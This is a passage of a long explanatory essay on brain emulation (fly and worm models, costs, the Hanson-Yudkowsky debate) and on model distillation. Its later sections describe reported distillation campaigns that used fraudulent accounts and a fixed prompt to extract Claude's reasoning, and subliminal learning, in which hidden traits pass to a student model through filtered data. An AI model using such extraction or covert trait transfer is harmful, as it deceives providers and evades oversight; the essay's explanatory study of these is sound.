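In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Philip Shiu had joined, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, The Transmitter reported. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating.

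Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account of the system, which joins Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Contact with sugar or imaginary dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the computer calculates the brain's response over the next 15 milliseconds. A few of the brain's outputs then become commands to the body, which moves for 15 milliseconds and so changes what the fly senses.

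Much of what viewers saw came from outside the brain model. The leg movements came from controllers that had learned to walk by imitating real flies. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a fly's brain towards its body, and Eon used a handful of them, such as two for steering and one for forward speed. The team chose by hand how much turning a given amount of firing should produce. A model of the visual system also ran, but it had little effect on what the fly did.

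Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movement from the positions of its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine. But engineers know what a steering wheel does because they designed it, while someone has to discover what the equivalent controls in a fly do. The company acknowledges that its demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

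Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered the announcement within weeks. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The worm model could then control the fly's body. Since worms have no legs, the ability to walk on six must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring. A convincing walk is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is right.

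More demonstrations followed in September 2026, soon after the release of a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Hobbyists posted videos of virtual fly brains playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The new connectome includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the female brain map lacks. This should eventually make it easier to connect a brain model to a body without choosing the connections by hand.

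The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations' code where he could find it. Most of them lacked a full loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it had trained heavily on a single song, did not work on others and made little use of what the fly "saw". Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by the gradient method that trains ordinary neural networks. Mineault thinks that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point". These projects searched for a network that could play a game, and used the fly's wiring only as the starting point.

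### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. Forty years later, no one has built a faithful emulation of the worm.

The OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate a worm since 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals passed only from the nervous system to the body, not back. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, added that feedback, and its worm zigzags towards food. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons. Its makers had suitable electrical recordings for five and estimated the properties of the rest from similar cells. Where they did not know the rules, they too used a search, adjusting the connections until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real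 worms.

The worm's wiring is a worse guide to its neural signals than one might expect. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because they also travelled outside the synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes any of them. Most of the worm's neurons also send signals that vary smoothly in strength, unlike the all-or-nothing firing in the fly model, so modellers need to know more about each neuron.

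The 1986 worm map combined images of several animals, and researchers later found that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model based on a composite map might behave like a typical worm, but it wouldn't be a copy of any particular one. This would matter far more when copying a person, because much of what a person knows is presumably in the details of the brain's wiring.

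One approach is to train a neural network to predict the worm's brain activity from past recordings, without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms. Their networks predicted activity about 20 seconds ahead, and they estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network might produce the right results through different internal causes than the worm's, which would make it a simulation.

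The worm shows that emulation need not follow soon after a complete wiring map. This does not cleanly refute Sandberg and Bostrom, who never claimed that wiring was enough. They wrote in 2008 that detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons were missing, and many still are.

### The rules for learning

A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Recent activity makes a synapse stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes or hours, and synapses form and disappear over days or weeks. The fly model covers only the millisecond responses. BAAIWorm also keeps its connection strengths fixed.

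Many neural networks keep working after engineers train them and freeze their weights, but a brain learns as it works. An emulation with fixed synapses might answer a question sensibly, but it couldn't form a lasting memory of having done so. A frozen copy of a machine-learning engineer would soon lose track of the experiment it was running.

The rules for learning are the most uncertain part of the procedure because they are hard to observe. To find out how experience changes a synapse, researchers have to measure the same synapse before and after. But the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail only work on dead tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not learn the way neurons in a living brain do.

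The lasting changes also depend on many molecular processes, including switching on genes and making new proteins. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect these changes. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, may hold a normal conversation and have no memory of it the next day. Similarly, an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might pass every test in its first hour, then drift away from the person it was supposed to copy.

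Errors in the fast responses may do less harm. People can lose a fair amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, which suggests that ordinary thought does not require every neuron to respond exactly right.

Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find the rules. At $100 each, a million would cost $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of scanning a human brain, and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. But the work may be needed only once, because most of the differences between people are probably in their wiring, and the rules may be much the same in everyone, just as one processor manual works for every cartridge. Later copies would then mostly require scanning, with some adjustment for genetic differences.

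### What would count as success, and when

Roadmaps need a definition of the goal, and the 2025 report proposes a minimum. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their report, require a minimal brain emulation to:

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate map of its synapses;
- distinguish between different types of cell;
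- model each neuron at least as a simple unit that fires;
- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

The fly model nearly meets these criteria. It falls short mainly on cell types, because its neurons differ only in being excitatory or inhibitory. The criteria do not include learning, so a model could meet all of them and still never change with experience. According to the full report, meeting these minimum criteria does not make an emulation faithful, because faithfulness depends on how well its predictions match the animal.

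Sandberg and Bostrom's own scale goes further, from an inventory of parts, through an emulation that behaves like a typical member of the species, to one that resembles a particular individual and has kept most of its memories and skills. To test for the higher levels, they suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still has the trained response. Judging by the 2025 report's survey of worm models, nobody has published such a result for any animal in which the memory came from the scan.

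Most of the data needed for a faithful model are missing, even for small animals. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any brain at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the neurons in the worm, and most of these are too slow to show individual signals. Researchers have also rarely recorded a brain's activity and mapped its wiring in the same animal. Without both kinds of data from the same animal, modellers can't easily learn to infer what a neuron does from how it looks.

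That inference becomes essential in larger brains. Microscopes can image frozen or resin-embedded tissue over years, but a living brain has to be recorded while it is active, and light does not penetrate far into the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete maps of mammalian brains to become possible long before complete recordings of their activity. They recommend first working out how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, then applying that knowledge to mammals.

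At today's price of about $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost about $7 billion. Mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, more than any project has ever cost. In an article that accompanied the report, Maximilian Schons guessed that a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. For a human emulation to cost that little, the total cost per neuron would have to fall below about a dollar.

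Schons described these figures as optimistic, and they depend on somebody first succeeding with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. He thought the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. Even his central date does not clearly refer to a copy of a particular person that can go on learning. A large increase in funding could bring the dates forward, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, but it could not make neurons grow or tissue absorb chemicals much faster.

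### How much understanding emulation needs

An optimist can point out that scanning has improved roughly in line with the hopes set out in the 2008 roadmap. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the first worm map. A fly model with only one adjustable number also made predictions that surprised experts, and if rules that crude can do this much, slightly better ones may achieve a great deal more.

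A fly's brain may be easier to copy than a mammal's. Its wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and accounts for much of the fly's behaviour, as Mineault notes, whereas a mammal's cortex depends far more on learning. The tests covered feeding and grooming, which are quick reactions to a stimulus. The roadmap's main scientific question, how much biological detail an emulation needs, was still open in the 2025 report.

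I think most neuroscientists would agree that the sceptic has the better case on timing, but neither reading contradicts the narrow claim that a brain could be copied without anyone knowing how people reason or how to write a program that does. Copying one requires a very good theory of neurons, including how they learn, and enough knowledge of behaviour to notice when the copy is going wrong. Most of that knowledge is still missing.

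This knowledge could also help people design AI. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that if people could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules, these might serve as a general learning system. The makers of the first emulation would know how a brain learns and could put the same rules into a machine with quite different wiring, although they might still not know what the copied brain's wiring was for.

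## Whether a copied mind could be improved, compared with a designed or trained one

Suppose a laboratory has copied the brain of a good physicist and now wants a better physicist. Its staff know how neurons respond and learn, but not why this arrangement of neurons is good at physics.

Chalmers asks whether a method of creating intelligence is *extendible*, meaning easy to improve in a way that yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent, though genetic engineering might change that. He doesn't think brain emulation is clearly extendible either. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program, and people who have trained or evolved a system can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

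Large neural networks are "easy" to improve in the sense that the people who train them know which changes usually help, such as more data or a larger network. The laboratory with the copied physicist doesn't know which changes would usually help. Improving neural networks can still be expensive, since each generation of large networks has tended to cost more to train than the last.

This is compatible with Chalmers's argument, which requires only that AI come from an extendible method or from one that soon leads to an extendible method. He thinks emulation would soon lead to one. Emulated brains might run on faster hardware or in large clusters, people might modify them, and studying them might reveal how thinking works.

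### Why a better copy is not a better mind

The first emulations would probably be confused or forgetful. Correcting their faults would make them more intelligent, but only until they were as good as the original minds. Similarly, fixing a bug in a console emulator may stop a game from crashing, but it won't make a dull game good.

A network trained to win at chess can become better than any human player because engineers score it by its wins. Engineers who build an emulation compare it with a particular brain and count any difference as an error, which limits how much the copy can improve on the original. They would correct a slip in the simulation even if it happened to make the copied physicist better at physics. To keep the slip, they would need a separate test of skill at physics, and they would then be searching for a better mind instead of copying one.

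### What it would take to run one

How much the laboratory could gain from speed and numbers depends on the hardware. The rough estimates here, from 2026, are based on a fairly realistic model in Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The model divides each neuron into five parts and recalculates the whole brain 10,000 times a second. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, this takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of the required operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 chips. Moving the data in and out of memory fast enough would need between 400,000 and a million.

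Most of this work is unnecessary. A neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times a second, so a synapse has no signal to pass on in more than 99.9 per cent of the steps. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives might cut the total calculation by a factor of 10 to 50. Storage then becomes the main constraint. At about 20 bytes per synapse, including the data it needs to keep learning, the model needs 3.4 million gigabytes, or about 42,000 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Dropping the weakest synapses might reduce the number of chips to 10,000, though nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work without them.

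A middle estimate is 20,000 chips for one emulation. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $40,000 an hour, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000.

It also couldn't run very fast. Each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of the brain's time, and every chip has to finish the step and exchange signals with the others before the next one starts. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, and the calculation takes about 11. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, too little to finish the calculation. Even five times is optimistic by present standards. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion much simpler neurons on 14,000 chips, at about 1/120 of real speed.

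### Faster and more numerous

Say that the laboratory runs 1,000 copies of its physicist at five times human speed. In one calendar year they do

1,000 copies × 5 = 5,000 researcher-years of work.

This would take 20 million H100s, about half of the world's projected stock of AI computing power at the end of 2026, and cost some $350 billion.

The figure of 5,000 leaves out time spent waiting and sleeping. Experiments don't run faster because the experimenter thinks faster. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for equipment, thinking five times as fast shortens the project by a factor of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.7. A faithful copy also needs sleep, during which the chips still cost money. The laboratory could restart a rested copy from a saved state every morning, but that copy would remember nothing of the previous day's work.

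The copies are also too similar. They begin with the same training and blind spots, so a thousand of them may pursue the same mistaken idea, whereas a thousand different physicists probably include someone who doubts it. Hall's example of the scientific community relied on this variety. Copies would diverge as they had different experiences, but they would still vary less than a thousand people with different upbringings.

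Copying a mind saves training time. Carl Shulman pointed out that an emulation could study first and be copied afterwards. Training 1,000 people in a speciality for five years takes 5,000 person-years. One emulation running at five times human speed could learn the same material in a calendar year, and every copy made after that would know it.

The laboratory can also choose whom to copy. Shulman imagined a workforce of millions with the ability of Einstein or von Neumann. This is a large gain over an ordinary research institute, but it comes only once, because improving the scans won't make the copies more able than the best physicist willing to be scanned.

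None of this makes any copy more intelligent than the original, and Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence. But the copies might design something better than themselves, because a group can design things that no member could design alone. The makers in the first section's example could design a mind only up to level 60. An extra 5,000 researcher-years a year might be enough if they lacked the labour to try enough ideas, but more copies at level 100 wouldn't help if they lacked an idea that nobody at that level can have.

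### Changing the copy

An emulation would give its makers access to every operation underlying the mind's functions, which the neuroscientist Koene (2011) calls full access. He proposed using it to modify the mind gradually and tentatively. The laboratory could save the physicist's state, strengthen a group of synapses or slow the fading of memories, and see whether she did better. If she did worse, it could restore the saved copy. Koene hoped to change even a mind's reward functions, roughly what it finds worth pursuing, while keeping the behaviour it needs to survive.

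This adds search to copying, and search can work without a theory. But a trial lasting a week of the physicist's own time would take nearly 34 hours, even at five times human speed, and cost about $1.3 million. Ten thousand such trials would cost about $13 billion. A week might also be too short to notice that a change in how synapses learn had gradually damaged her judgement.

Training a neural network is far more efficient because the gradient shows how to adjust every weight at once. Engineers could try to adjust an emulation's synapses in the same way, as some people have done to make connectomes play video games. But if they adjusted trillions of synapses to raise a score, they would be training a network that had merely started out as a person. It might be very capable, but they would have little reason to expect it to keep the person's memories or character.

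Chalmers considers the possibility that human minds are at a local maximum, with no easy path to more intelligent systems nearby, though he finds it fairly implausible. Natural selection has had a long time to find small changes that help, so most random changes to an emulation would probably do harm. But selection was limited to brains that could fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. An emulation has neither limit, so it could have more neurons, though someone would still have to work out where to connect them.

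The emulations in failed trials might also be people. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that adjusting emulations until they stay sane could involve torture and murder. The economist Robin Hanson replied that he saw nothing obviously unethical about experimenting on a willing volunteer or on oneself. But a volunteer's consent before the scan doesn't clearly cover experiments on a copy who later changes her mind.

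Neuroscientists could also use full access to a copied mind for research. They could record every neuron, replay the same minute of thought with one synapse altered, and compare the result with an unaltered copy. They can't do this with a living brain. Such experiments would make theories of thinking much easier to test, but researchers would still have to come up with the theories. They already have this kind of access to trained neural networks and can explain only parts of what goes on inside them.

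### Porting a mind

Hanson expected people to make emulations before they understood minds. He compared the process to porting software, or moving a program from one kind of computer to another. Emulators, like those for old console games, let people do this without understanding the program.

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, objected that "porting" is the wrong word for copying a mind. Porting means modifying software to suit a new machine, which programmers can do only if they understand the software. He was right about the usual meaning. The difference matters for improvement because someone who has ported a program knows enough about it to change other things too, whereas someone who has only emulated the machine it runs on does not.

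Lee's larger objection was that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both, so the comparison doesn't extend to natural systems like brains. Designed machines are certainly easier to emulate. Hobbyists have simulated the 6502, a processor in many early home computers, from a map of its transistors, without first working out what each group of transistors was for. Its designers had made sure that small electrical variations wouldn't matter, and the brain had no designer to do that. But the fly model described in the previous section is at least a small exception to Lee's rule, because it reproduced some of the reactions of an animal nobody designed, using the animal's wiring.

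If Hanson is right, the first emulations would be poorly understood for some time. He thought it would take time to learn how to modify human nature substantially, and his years as an AI researcher led him to expect larger reorganisations of minds to be very hard, though he allowed that a society made enormously rich by emulations might manage them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that human-level machine intelligence would be enough to transform the economy, so growth wouldn't require more intelligent minds.

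### The exchange of 2008

Hanson set out this picture in November 2008 during a long debate with Yudkowsky, which Shulman joined. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

Hanson expected the first successful project to work on making emulations cheaper. Engineers would simplify the simulation, check that the emulation was still sane, and soon find savings of several orders of magnitude. Further savings would then be hard to find. Yudkowsky accepted that people might emulate a whole bird without understanding it, but he thought it a much stronger claim that they could make the emulation thousands of times more efficient without knowing how the bird worked. He argued that anyone who could do that to a human emulation without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Without such upgrades, Hanson's scenario was "just more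 of the same but faster" and not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings relative to a first emulation, which would probably be far more detailed than necessary. The hardware estimates above partly support him. Updating synapses only when signals arrive, storing numbers less precisely and dropping weak synapses might reduce the number of chips by a factor of ten to a hundred, and the first two of these require skill at simulation but no theory of thought. They also leave the mind almost unchanged, so they don't show how to upgrade it, contrary to what Yudkowsky inferred. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against a further thousandfold saving, because engineers would have to discover which details of the brain don't matter to thinking, and that is part of understanding how it thinks.

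Shulman thought the process could feed on itself. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design of emulations, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s),

because the researchers now running add to the stock of knowledge, and the knowledge makes researchers cheaper to run. He argued that steady growth would require *e* to depend on *s* in a very specific way, and that a project with much more hardware would get an explosion.

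The equation supports only part of this. Ten times the hardware makes the same sequence of events happen ten times as fast, so a doubling that took a year takes about five weeks. But whether the doublings speed up or slow down depends on *e* alone. Suppose that a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years behind it and enough hardware for 5,000 researchers. Its knowledge then doubles as follows:

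| Effect on efficiency of doubling the knowledge | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 41 per cent | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Quadruples | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but if the easy savings run out, as Hanson expects, projects would eventually fall to the first row or below it. Efficiency also has a limit, since there must be some smallest program that still behaves like the physicist. *e* counts how many researchers the hardware can run, not how clever they are. Even the bottom row leads only to a vast number of human-level minds that each need little computing power, unless they use the time to make something else.

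Shulman expected them to do that. He asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each run a thousand times as fast as a person. He suggested that the copies could surely write a superhuman AI within a month, especially with working emulations to experiment on. They would do about 83 million researcher-years of work in that month. In a later paper, Shulman noted that sufficiently faithful emulations could substitute for people in almost any cognitive task, which would include AI research.

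This is the most plausible way for a copied mind to lead to a better one, though the emulations would be designing or training a new kind of mind rather than improving themselves. It would also require far more computing power than current hardware provides. A hundred years in eight hours is about 110,000 times human speed, compared with the five times estimated above, and a million copies running at even human speed would need 500 times the AI hardware projected for the end of 2026. Shulman was describing a future in which an emulation already cost less than a skilled worker's wages, so the hardware shortfall is a reason to doubt that this will happen soon, but it doesn't undermine the reasoning.

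Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether the first project would get far ahead of its competitors. Shulman thought it would, because its researchers would be its own cheap emulations. Hanson replied that anyone with money can invest in research, and that a firm using its own emulations gives up the rent it could have charged others for them. That dispute is about who would profit, and it doesn't affect whether emulations can be made more intelligent.

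### Competing with other kinds of AI

An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human-speed thought, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Trained AI is cheaper still for tasks it can do. A language model can draft a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, and the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model. These comparisons suggest that emulations would never compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, but they rely on several assumptions.

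The hardware price is the least certain figure. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation was the late 2040s, and today's rental prices will be out of date by then. If the cost of the necessary hardware halved every three years for 21 years, it would fall 128-fold. An emulation would then cost about $310 an hour, or around $60 per hour of thought at five times human speed, which is well below the professional's fee. Emulations could therefore compete with people eventually, but cheaper hardware would help trained AI just as much, so the gap between emulations and trained AI would stay the same.

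That gap depends partly on how much detail the emulation includes. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does. The less demanding version of the emulation above still needs several hundred times as many, because its makers don't know which of the brain's processes they can leave out. Knowing more about this would narrow the gap, but anyone with that knowledge could probably use it to build a new system without the parts of the brain that manage digestion and balance.

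The comparison also assumes that trained AI will be able to do the work by the time emulations arrive. That looks likely if Schons's dates are roughly right, since language models already do part of the research at the companies that make them. If progress in training stalled well below human level, or governments halted it for decades, emulations might be the only systems able to do the work. Someone who wants her own mind to continue, or wants the judgement of a particular colleague, would need an emulation even if a cheaper AI had been trained on the same books.

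### Borrowing from the brain before copying it

Partial knowledge of the brain, such as its rules for learning, may lead to a capable new kind of AI long before anyone can copy a whole brain. Its makers could extend its abilities by enlarging it or training it on more data, whereas people who copied a brain would have no such method.

To some extent this has already happened. The idea of a neural network came from biology, and the visual system inspired convolutional networks, which detect the same feature wherever it appears in an image. Both preceded any working emulation of an animal. Neuroscience has contributed less since then, with little influence on the usual method for computing gradients or on the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Training could still run into a limit that researchers can overcome only by learning something new about the brain. A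 project to emulate the brain might well make that discovery, and its sponsors would then have a strong reason to build a new machine based on it and leave the emulation unfinished.

The routes therefore differ in how well their makers can improve the first working system. *Distillation* trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, so it copies the other model's behaviour but not its inner workings.

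| Route | What the maker must know | What comes out | How to improve it | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | How to do the task, in enough detail to write it down | A program whose makers can usually explain it | Find the weak part and rewrite it | Excellent at many narrow tasks; no general mind |
| Search or training | How to score results, and which architectures and learning rules work | A network whose makers did not write its weights | More data or computing power, or a better training program | Today's leading AI systems |
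| Brain emulation | How to scan a brain, and how neurons respond and learn | A mind like the original, with the same knowledge and limits | Run it faster, copy it or experiment on it; going further needs search or theory | Some reactions of a fly; no faithful copy of any whole animal |
| Distillation | How to train a network, and how to get outputs from the model being copied | A model that behaves much like its teacher, often a smaller one | Use a better teacher or more of its outputs, or add another kind of training | In routine use for language models |

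## Copying what a system does without copying how it works

Distillation, unlike brain emulation, copies a system's behaviour without copying its parts. Somebody gives inputs to a trained model (the *teacher*), records its outputs, and trains another model (the *student*) to produce the same outputs. Nobody has to look inside the teacher, and the student may work in quite a different way.

### How distillation works

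Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed in 2006 that one small network could learn to match the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and usual form. They pointed out that a model's wrong answers contain information. A model that is almost certain a photograph shows a BMW will still give tiny probabilities to a garbage truck and a carrot, but the garbage truck will get much more than the carrot, and a student network can't learn that from the label "car" alone.

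A classifier first computes a score, *z*, for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, so that the small ones become large enough to learn from. Here are some invented scores for the BMW photograph, with a student that has the garbage truck and the carrot the wrong way round:

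| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's scores | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 5 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |

The student's loss has two parts. Both use the *cross-entropy*, H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln q_i, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p:

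L = a × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − a) × H(correct label, student at 1)

The number *a* sets the balance between copying the teacher and getting the right answer. Hinton's team usually got the best results by giving the correct label considerably less weight. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the gradients of the first part by about that much.

In the example, the label is almost no help. The student gives "car" a probability of 99.3 per cent at the normal temperature, so the second cross-entropy is only 0.007, the same as the teacher would get. The first cross-entropy is 0.99, compared with 0.83 if the student matched the teacher perfectly, and its gradient raises the garbage truck's score and lowers the carrot's. These changes would be more than 100 times smaller if the temperature were 1 throughout.

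Hinton and his co-authors tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because it had learned that "3" was hardly ever the answer. After they raised its built-in tendency to answer "3", it misread only 14. They chose the size of that correction to suit the test, which makes the result look a little better than it should. Still, the smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the large one's probabilities for other digits, such as a 2 that looked slightly like a 3.

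The copier can train a network to imitate the teacher without knowing how the teacher distinguishes a 3 from an 8, but has to know how to choose an architecture, run the training loop and pick inputs that cover what the teacher can do.

### Style and ability

A language model's "classes" are *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that might come next. A company that sells access to its model usually returns the text without the probabilities. An outsider can still copy the model by taking another trained model and training it further on that text, which is called *fine-tuning*.

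Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion weights on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, one model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

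Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When the researchers trained a model on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 questions about facts from Wikipedia, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. They concluded that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would require a far larger and more varied set of examples, or a better model to start from. Their broad training data was about a thousand times smaller than the data used in such models' original training.

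Later work had better starting models and more informative examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that had passed a check, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The models were tested on a 2024 American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, so a confident tone could not raise their scores. R1 got 79.8 per cent of the answers right, and a fine-tuned model about a twentieth of its size got 72.6 per cent. When the same small model was trained by trial and error instead, without R1's examples, it got only 47 per cent.

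These results are consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation works in a narrow field and depends on the starting model. They also show that such a field can be valuable. A student model trained on each step of a solution has far more to learn from than one trained only on the answer.

### Accusations of large-scale copying

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter of 12 February 2026 in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million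 exchanges with its model Claude.

The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives its figures for four of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
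| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators used a fixed instruction in every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer, and then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on that reasoning. If an average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as the largest imitation set in the 2023 experiments. That would close the gap in quantity that Gudibande's team found discouraging.

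Two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China publicly rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. Computer Weekly and Tom's Hardware both note that people have also accused the American companies of training on others' work without permission.

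The counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and they don't show how much any model gained from the exchanges. Some of the alleged use wasn't distillation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba also used Claude for research on model architecture and learning methods. That would be help with design, which could remain useful after a company's model had caught up with Claude.

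### Traits that nobody meant to copy

A student can also pick up traits that the copier never asked for and can't see in the data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In a typical experiment, researchers make a teacher prefer owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out everything but the numbers, fine-tune a student on them, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student becomes much more likely to name the owl.

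A hypothetical network with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a question about numbers is the sum of the two weights, and its liking for owls is the second weight. Training the teacher to like owls raises its second weight to 1, which also changes its answer about numbers from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains only on the teacher's answers about numbers. Both weights affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises them together until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although its training data included nothing about animals. In a network where the liking for owls depended on a weight that didn't affect answers about numbers, the student would have learned the same answers without gaining any liking for owls.

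Cloud's team proved that, under certain conditions, a general version of this holds for students that start from the same weights as their teachers. They found no transfer between models with unrelated starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the limits of this with small language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than any student did in a comparison group whose teachers had no such preference.

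| How teacher and student were related | Students affected | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect appears too often in the last three rows to be chance. The fourth row, for instance, has 5,010 affected students, where chance would rarely have produced more than about 590. So the teacher and student don't have to start from the same weights, but the effect is far weaker if they don't.

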